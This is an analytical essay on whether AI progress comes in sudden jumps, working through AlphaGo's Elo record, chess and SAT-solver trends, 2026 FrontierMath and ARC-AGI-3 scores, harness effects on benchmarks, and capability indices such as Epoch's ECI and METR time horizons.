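The best Go programs of the time used Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo kept this method and added neural networks for the two hardest parts, choosing which moves to examine and judging unfinished positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main networks. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, and a value network estimates which player will win from a position.

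The team trained them in three stages. First, it trained a policy network to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS server. The network was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. Second, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. The team adjusted the copy to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely, a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The new network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

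For the third stage, the team generated 30 million new games between its networks, kept one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner. The team needed so many games because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. When the team used complete human games instead, the network memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on others. With one position per game, both errors were about 0.23.

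During a game, each simulation follows the moves with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *P* is the policy network's probability for it. As in the UCT formula, *N* is the number of simulations from the position and *n* is the number that tried this move. The constant *c* was 5 in AlphaGo's first match. Under UCT, a program has to try every legal move, because an untried move has an infinite bonus. In AlphaGo, after 100 simulations, an untried move has a bonus of 15 if the policy network gives it a probability of 30 percent, but only 0.05 if the probability is 0.1 percent. The search therefore spends most of its time on moves that a strong human might play. When it adds a new position to the tree, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated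 game.

The policy network that had learned only from humans worked better in this search than the stronger one that had also learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose from a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

The team also removed parts of the program to see how much each contributed. On one machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,077 without the policy network, and 1,457 without either. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in the team's tests, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo was still rated higher than Crazy Stone without the simulated games, at 2,177, but the policy network playing with no search reached only 1,517. The ratings therefore don't support Brundage's claim that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search.

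### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion. He lost all five formal games in London between 5 and 9 October 2015, though he won two of five informal games with less thinking time. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. In March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Lee had said he was confident he could win. A later version, playing online as Master, won all 60 of its games against top professionals around the start of 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

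All these versions learned partly from human games. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and its search didn't use simulated games. During training, tree search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The team trained the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, which made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

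The table gives ratings from DeepMind's internal tournaments. CPUs are ordinary processors, GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Program | Date | Main result | Hardware in the tournament | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | – | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
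| AlphaGo Master | January and May 2017 | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | October 2017 | 89–11 against Master | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

DeepMind tied this scale to human ratings by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2,908. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans. But the highest ratings are less certain than they look, because the only strong opponents in the tournament were other versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind claimed Master was three handicap stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, but Silver and colleagues had equated one amateur grade with about 230 points, which would make the 1,119-point gap between the two versions worth almost five stones.

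### The dispute over the trend

In response to the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took the figure from Silver and colleagues, who had written that people previously believed the feat to be at least a decade away. The figure described people's expectations, and nobody had obtained it by fitting a line to past results. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, that AlphaGo's technical precursors would not form a smooth series on a graph of playing strength.

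Brundage thinks observers should adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before they call it a leap. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on up to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. The AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on a rival project at Facebook. Brundage proposes tracking small teams with modest computers separately from large teams with enormous ones, a distinction that is lost when AlphaGo's biggest version is compared with Crazy Stone.

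Rival programs were also improving. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, used neural networks and had risen two or three grades in a few months to a solid 5 dan on KGS. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its author had added neural networks too.

He also compared Crazy Stone with AlphaGo running on its weakest hardware, 48 CPUs and a single GPU. That version of AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, and he inferred that much of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware.

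Silver and colleagues' measurements support only part of this. The largest cluster, with 280 GPUs, was used in a scaling test, while AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 176. The larger cluster added only 28 Elo points. Even on a single machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it four handicap stones. The single machine already led by 961 points, and the match cluster added 250. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) puts the cluster's contribution at around 200 points.

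The single-GPU version is also an odd benchmark for the method. A second GPU raised its rating by 557 points, while the next two added 112 and the next four added 40. This suggests that one GPU could not run the networks fast enough for the 40 parallel searches. The two-GPU version was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Both versions had two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone had five.

The hardware also did not help much without the new method. On a machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, AlphaGo without either of its main networks was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs. Crazy Stone's simulated games contained more hand-written Go knowledge, so this is not a pure comparison of methods. GPUs were valuable to AlphaGo because it had networks to run on them, so it is hard to divide the credit between the hardware and the method.

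### An estimate in years

KGS grades show the earlier trend against which to measure the jump. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan by the time of the AlphaGo paper, so programs had gained five grades in about six years, or 0.83 a year. Since this baseline ends with the programs of 2015, the predicted record for that year is Crazy Stone's 1,929 points.

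The version that beat Fan Hui had a rating of 3,140 in the same tournament, 1,211 points above the prediction. At 230 points a grade, its discontinuity is:

1,211 ÷ 230 ÷ 0.83 = 6.3 years

The ratings of the other programs in the tournament suggest a different conversion rate between points and grades. GNU Go, at 5 kyu, had 431 points, and Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, had 1,929. They were ten grades apart, so each grade was worth about 150 points. The table uses both rates and includes results for AlphaGo with less hardware.

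| AlphaGo's hardware | Lead over Crazy Stone (Elo) | Discontinuity at 230 points a grade (years) | Discontinuity at 150 points a grade (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 961 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 809 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 252 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The handicap games suggest a figure between those in the two columns. Four handicap stones, worth three free moves under the tournament's rules, raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or 199 per move. At that rate, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about 7.3 years ahead.

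The hardware adjustment is incomplete. Even the version with one GPU probably had more computing power than Crazy Stone, and a fair test would have to run AlphaGo on 32 CPUs or compare it with a rival designed for GPUs. The adjustment also leaves out training, which used 50 GPUs for about a month. However, part of the apparent gain from hardware came from finding a way to use it.

The choice of baseline matters even more. A forecaster who used only the fast years from 2009 to 2012, when Zen gained 1.3 grades a year, would have predicted 9 dan for 2015. AlphaGo, at the equivalent of 11.3 dan, would then have been only 1.7 years early. A forecast based on the slow years from 2012 to 2015, with a gain of one grade in three years, would have made AlphaGo about 16 years early. Both figures are for the match version of AlphaGo and assume 230 points a grade. Counting Zen's brief spell at 7 dan as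 the record would reduce the main estimate by about one year.

A reasonable estimate is six to ten years of progress for the raw jump, and one to six and a half years for the versions with one or two GPUs. AlphaGo was well above the trend in October 2015, but its jump was probably smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Yudkowsky's figure of at least a decade is at or above the top of the raw range.

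Including the next two years strengthens the case for a break. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best version of AlphaGo gained about 2,040 points, roughly five times the earlier rate. If the old trend had continued, the record in October 2017 would have been about 2,310. Assuming 230 points a grade, AlphaGo Zero was 15 years ahead of that, and it used only four TPUs. The match against Fan Hui looks like a moderate jump in level at the start of a much larger change in rate, although the uncertainty about the highest ratings applies here too.

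Another measure of the jump is how long the rest of the field took to catch up, which Sempere also used for the *Great Eastern*. In the Go forum post *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, written just after Zen beat a 6-dan professional with two handicap stones, Uberdude likened AlphaGo to a "helicopter airlift onto the summit" and reported that other programs were still climbing. By July 2017, 21 months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Zen and another program, CGI, had each won two games without a handicap against a 9-dan professional, according to computer-go.info. But DeepMind had published its methods in January 2016, so its rivals could copy them. They would probably have needed longer on their own.

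Issawiki asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best design was. The tests with parts removed show that designs of intermediate strength were possible, with ratings from 1,457 to 2,890, but not when the team first built anything like them. A dated record of the team's prototypes could settle whether its progress was gradual.

The record also doesn't show how much of the jump came from new ideas and how much from extra effort, because a large team, expensive hardware and the value network all arrived in Go together. Christiano attributes the jump to low earlier investment, while Yudkowsky attributes it to a few powerful additions to known techniques, and both explanations fit these facts. If Christiano is right, such jumps should be rarer in fields where many groups are already competing. But some people who accept his explanation for Go reply that very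 few groups were aiming at general intelligence either, so one of them might get just as far ahead of the rest.

### Passage through the human range

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. They were already better than human beginners by 1987, and Grace dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 percent of games, so she reasons that it was probably stronger than Ke Jie even if Master's win over him was somewhat lucky.

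The last part of the range took much less time, with only 19 months between the win over a 2-dan professional and the win over Ke Jie. Brundage notes that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. He thinks this may mean that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. He suggests that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with faster machines, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one jump.

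### Forecasts and surprise

Predictions of when a computer would beat humans at Go varied widely. According to *Notch one more for computers*, the New York Times thought in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year and a half later.

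Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also predicted in 2007 that a machine would beat the best human players in about ten years. His date was good, but he doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role in such a machine, and AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to beat Lee. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum discussion from around 2011, a player guessed that it would be "maybe 10 years" until programs surpassed humans. People gave the same answer in 2007, around 2011 and in 2014, which suggests that "ten years" was a conventional way of saying "not soon".

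Brundage reports two better forecasts. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. In 2015, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

Yamashita's success was partly luck. He extrapolated from the fast progress of the years before 2011, and progress then slowed. Brundage thinks a new extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. AlphaGo made up the lost ground, so Yamashita's original forecast was nearly right. Still, he used a method that others could check and update, which they could not do with the guesses of ten years.

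On the eve of the Lee match, Brundage made a forecast too. He used DeepMind's measurements to extrapolate the relation between GPUs and Elo ratings to about five minutes of computing time per move. This gave a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level, without counting any improvement in the algorithms. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. His forecast was easier to make than Coulom's because DeepMind had by then published the program's design and test results.

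Experts in Go programs were among the people most surprised, perhaps partly because they had spent years watching small teams improve their programs a little at a time. Someone who considered what a large company could do had less reason to expect the same pace. According to Brundage, experts on game-playing AI at a gathering about a year before his essay generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress.

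Some of AlphaGo's methods were also public. In May 2014, a reader of a blog that had reposted part of *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning for Go, but expected this to fall short of the best programs. In 2015, several members of the future AlphaGo team published a network that had learned only from human games and won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program. After reinforcement learning, AlphaGo's policy network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi without any search. Outsiders could see only the first result, because DeepMind played Fan Hui in private and did not announce the outcome for more than three months.

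### Go since AlphaGo

In December 2017, DeepMind extended the self-play method with AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. The release of free programs mattered more to Go players. *Timeline of AlphaGo* dates the first version of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's approach, to 25 October 2017, less than a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Search still adds a lot to the strength of KataGo, a later open-source program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one KataGo network has a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With eight simulations a move, it reaches about 3,063, which would put it among the world's top 500 players. With 512, it reaches about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. Each doubling of simulations adds roughly the same number of points, whichever network the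 program uses.

The same researchers trained adversarial policies, programs designed to exploit one particular opponent, and used them to beat KataGo. Their estimate of KataGo's rating depends on strength being transitive, meaning that a program that beats strong players will also beat anyone those players would beat. An adversary that has learned an opponent's specific faults can break this rule, as Gailly did against HandTalk in 1998. An Elo rating measures a program's strength against the kinds of players it has met, so even a very large lead does not guarantee a win against someone who has studied the program's weaknesses.

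Human play changed too. Scientific American describes a study by Shin and colleagues that scored the quality of professionals' moves and found it fairly uniform for 66 years before AI beat the human champions. After 2016 and 2017, quality rose and players made more of their novel moves early in the game. The improvement began about 18 months after the Lee match, around the time Leela Zero appeared. AlphaGo had shown by March 2016 that better play was possible, but most professionals could not use it to analyse their own games. Their play seems to have improved only once they could run a similar program themselves.

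## Performance records on single AI tasks

The records for computer chess go back further than those for Go and are more regular. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. No record was ten years ahead of this trend, though a notable jump in 2008 put the best program four years ahead.

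### The chess jump of 2008

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that the best chess rating rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. She traced a jump of roughly 200 points, equal to four years of progress at that rate, to two simultaneous changes. The SSDF moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead. Two other rating lists recorded large jumps without changing their hardware, so better software must explain part of the gain.

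Grace saw no further progress between that jump and 2013, so at that point the record could have looked like a burst followed by a stall. The best program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That is an average gain of about 47 points a year, close to the earlier rate, so the jump and the stall roughly cancelled out.

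### Gains from algorithms and from hardware

Grace's report covers logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. In these fields, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware, or about a third to a half of the total.

Running old and new programs on the same machine can separate the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. Rybka 1.1 was the best chess program of 2006, and Rybka 4.1 was about 200 rating points stronger on equivalent hardware. Estimates of the hardware's share are less certain. In the 1970s, the programmer Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added about 200 points, at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. A program needs to be about six times faster to search one level deeper,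 so each doubling of speed was worth about 77 points. Levy and Newborn, two writers on computer chess, tried to confirm the 200-point figure from the ratings of the best programs between 1978 and 1989. Their calculation attributed all of the improvement to hardware and none to software, which Grace finds implausible.

In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, algorithms became 3,300 times faster while hardware became 1,600 times faster. But many such examples came from people who wanted to show how much algorithms had improved. Grace trusts competitions more, because the organisers choose the tests before they know the results.

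Her data on Boolean satisfiability also show that a field can improve steadily while its individual problems are solved one at a time and very abruptly. In these problems, a program must decide whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Performance in competitions improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. On one well-known problem, though, programs from 1994 failed to find an answer within 3,000 seconds, while a program from 1996 took 0.21 seconds, which is at least 14,000 times faster. Another problem in the same collection was one that no program could yet solve in 2001. A researcher had picked these problems to illustrate fast progress, so they don't show how common such leaps are.

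AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead on ImageNet is based on a much shorter record, with only two years of earlier contest results. Two annual results give one yearly change, which is enough to calculate a rate but not to estimate how much that rate normally varies. The contest results alone are not enough to tell whether AlexNet reflected a very good year or a rare break. Some observers found progress of this kind startling. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that vision and language software usually levelled off well below human ability, but he named a recent success by Hinton as a notable exception.

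### Crossing the range of human skill

AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human player. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200, while the highest human rating on record is 2,882. A 1957 program already played at about 800, and Rybka 1.2 passed the best human rating 49 years later, in 2006. Grace estimates that the same progress in Go took more than 30 years.

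The chess dates are approximate. The rating for 1957 comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. The end date depends on comparing ratings from games between programs with ratings from games between people. If Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 is used as the end instead, the period is 40 years.

Even at a steady pace, the last part of the crossing can look sudden. The time it takes is:

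years = width of the range in points ÷ points gained per year

At 50 points a year, a program takes about 42 years to improve from 800 to 2,882, but only 14 years to cover the part above professional level. Someone who follows matches against one champion sees an even quicker change. A program 200 points weaker than the champion can expect to score 24 percent. Eight years later it is 200 points stronger than the champion and can expect 76 percent. People who ignored computer chess until a program could threaten the champion would therefore have seen only the last part of decades of improvement.

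Between its matches against Fan Hui and Ke Jie, AlphaGo gained nearly 1,100 points a year on DeepMind's rating scale. At that rate, a program goes from a ten-to-one underdog to a ten-to-one favourite against the same opponent in about nine months. In chess, the same change would take 16 years.

### FrontierMath and faulty problems

The fastest records of 2025 and 2026 cover months rather than decades. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best Tier 4 score was about 5 percent in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It reached 48 percent in May 2026 and 97.6 percent in September, when OpenAI tested its new model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rounds this to 98 percent in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

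Progress sped up in both percentage points and log-odds, so the acceleration is not just a product of the percentage scale. The monthly gain rose from 4.3 percentage points before May to 12.4 afterwards. In log-odds, it rose from about 0.29 to 0.95.

However, the test changed between the last two scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. A system gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so faulty keys lower the highest possible score. If a fifth of the old keys were wrong, a system that scored 48 percent would really have solved 60 percent of the problems, and the monthly gain in log-odds would have risen from 0.31 to 0.82, which is still a clear acceleration. This calculation can't account for the possibility that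 Epoch AI may also have removed problems that were unusually hard or easy.

A test of 43 problems also measures high scores coarsely. One more mistake would have lowered Astra's final log-odds by about 0.7, most of a month's progress. Published scores can also change for other reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI's launch post first listed a rival model at 87.8 percent on FrontierMath, then at 78 percent and finally at 83 percent.

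### ARC-AGI-3 on three scales

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the system used, and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for that level. Testers stop the system at about five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least about 4 percent and an unfinished one earns nothing. Later levels count for more. Beating the human earns a small bonus, but a game's score can't exceed 100 percent.

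When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for Anthropic's new model on 24 July. Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows all three records on different scales, including the square root, which roughly undoes the squaring in the score. The last column shows how far Astra was ahead of the trend from March to July.

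| Scale | March | 24 July | 3 September | Monthly gain to July | Monthly gain to September | Astra's lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 0.50 | 30.16 | 62.7 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 3.0 months |
| Square root of score (%) | 7.1 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 0.7 months |
| Log-odds | −5.29 | −0.84 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 months |

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". Progress tripled in speed on the plain score, and Astra was three months ahead of trend, but when the score is converted to log-odds, Astra arrived almost exactly on trend. Log-odds are meant for success rates, and this score is not strictly one, but it should behave rather like one. ARC Prize noticed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so most levels should score near zero or near full marks.

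The table's three points are too few to show that the rate was constant, and the records between them, which the table leaves out, suggest that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent around the beginning of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 percent on 9 July. With these included, log-odds rose by about 0.5 a month until June, 1.4 a month until 9 July, 3.3 a month over the next two weeks, and 1.0 a month after that.

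The lowest scores are also weak evidence. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.25 to 0.50 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 67 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5 percent on an earlier test in the series as mostly noise. If the same applies here, there is very little evidence for the first part of the trend.

Test conditions also changed. In June, ARC Prize reworded its instructions to encourage models to carry information forward, but it did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. It tested Opus 5 only at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7 percent came from the "max" setting. Astra scored 54.8 percent at "high", and using that score would lower the last monthly gain in log-odds to about 0.8. These problems are far too small to account for the total gain, but they could hide a change in its pace.

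### The effect of the harness

A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It determines which tools the model can use, what memory it has and how many attempts it gets. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

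| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its provider's memory features than at the highest setting without them. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

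OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed that memory has a large effect.

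According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores need a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The 99.9 percent score matters more to a customer who can use the memory features, but a historian needs scores measured under the same conditions at every date. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent from the standard harness, when the comparable figure was 62.7. Mixing harnesses can create a discontinuity. If 99.9 percent followed Opus 5's 30.16 on a chart, the monthly gain in log-odds would be almost six instead of one.

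A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the answers. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains reflect human effort on particular games and do not carry over to new ones.

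### Practice, baselines and ceilings

In ARC-AGI-1, the first test in this series, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The test's creator, François Chollet, also saw a sudden leap in scores. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0 to 5 percent, and that the company's o3 system then scored 75.7 percent in December 2024. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, that gain would have taken more than fifty years.

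Other programs had already done much better than the GPT models. *ARC-AGI-2* lists 17 percent for the winner of a 2020 contest and 56 percent for a leading entry in 2024. If these programs set the baseline, top scores had been rising about ten points a year, and o3 was only about two years ahead of that trend. The jump among language models was real, but the jump in the best score by any kind of program was much smaller.

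OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so this training may explain part of its score. Developers can go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with the two earlier tests, whether deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that the puzzles were in the model's training data, but not that Google was trying to raise its score.

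Hidden test questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that all eight systems with scores on both the public and semi-private versions of ARC-AGI-1 did worse on the semi-private one, by 5 to 38 points. The semi-private puzzles are also harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

A test stops measuring progress once scores approach 100 percent. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 98.5 percent in both June and November 2026. Over the same months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5 to 100 percent. The list omits the harness used for each result, though its figure of 99.95 percent for Astra matches the Provider Adapter run. If the later results used similar harnesses, Google came within three points of Astra in about six weeks, and Anthropic did so in just over nine.

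When scores are close to the maximum, a benchmark can also hide differences between systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both score 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44 percent and Inkling 2.55 percent. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap, but the first two results gave no reason to expect it.

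## Indices that combine many AI tasks

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost the maximum in less than a year, so it can't be used to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. To track progress over longer periods, researchers put many easy and hard tests on one scale.

### How the scores are calculated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model one score, estimated from about 50 benchmarks. Most models have taken only a minority of them, so a plain average would reward a model for taking the easy ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed to compare people who have answered different exam questions. In the ECI, each benchmark acts as one question:

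expected score = *σ*(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a*, the discrimination, sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. If *a* is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27 percent, a model at it scores 50, and a model two units above it scores 88. If *a* is 2, the same three models score 12, 50 and 98 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce all the known scores. The abilities of two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

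The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Elo ratings. On the current scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits this curve:

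chance of success = *σ*(*a* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50 percent. Suppose that *a* is 1, the logarithms are to base 2, and a model has a horizon of 60 minutes. It will complete about 73 percent of half-hour tasks and 27 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 23 minutes. All these times are for a human worker, and the model may be much faster.

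### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether progress had sped up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
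| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Allows a level jump and a new rate |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | Allows a new rate without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Accelerates, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rate keeps rising |
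| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | The extra growth multiplies by a fixed factor every year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*) | Reaches infinity at time *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can match old data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how well it predicted later results, added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also removed observations to see whether the top-ranked curve changed. Preparing the data in four different ways led to the same broad conclusions.

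Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The best predictions overall came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another line to all other models. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Several curves that accelerate continuously also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters a lot for forecasting, because a split between reasoning and other models implies a new but constant pace, while a hyperbola implies one that rises without limit. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Within the same few months, developers began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them, so the split between reasoning and other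 models reflects several changes at once.

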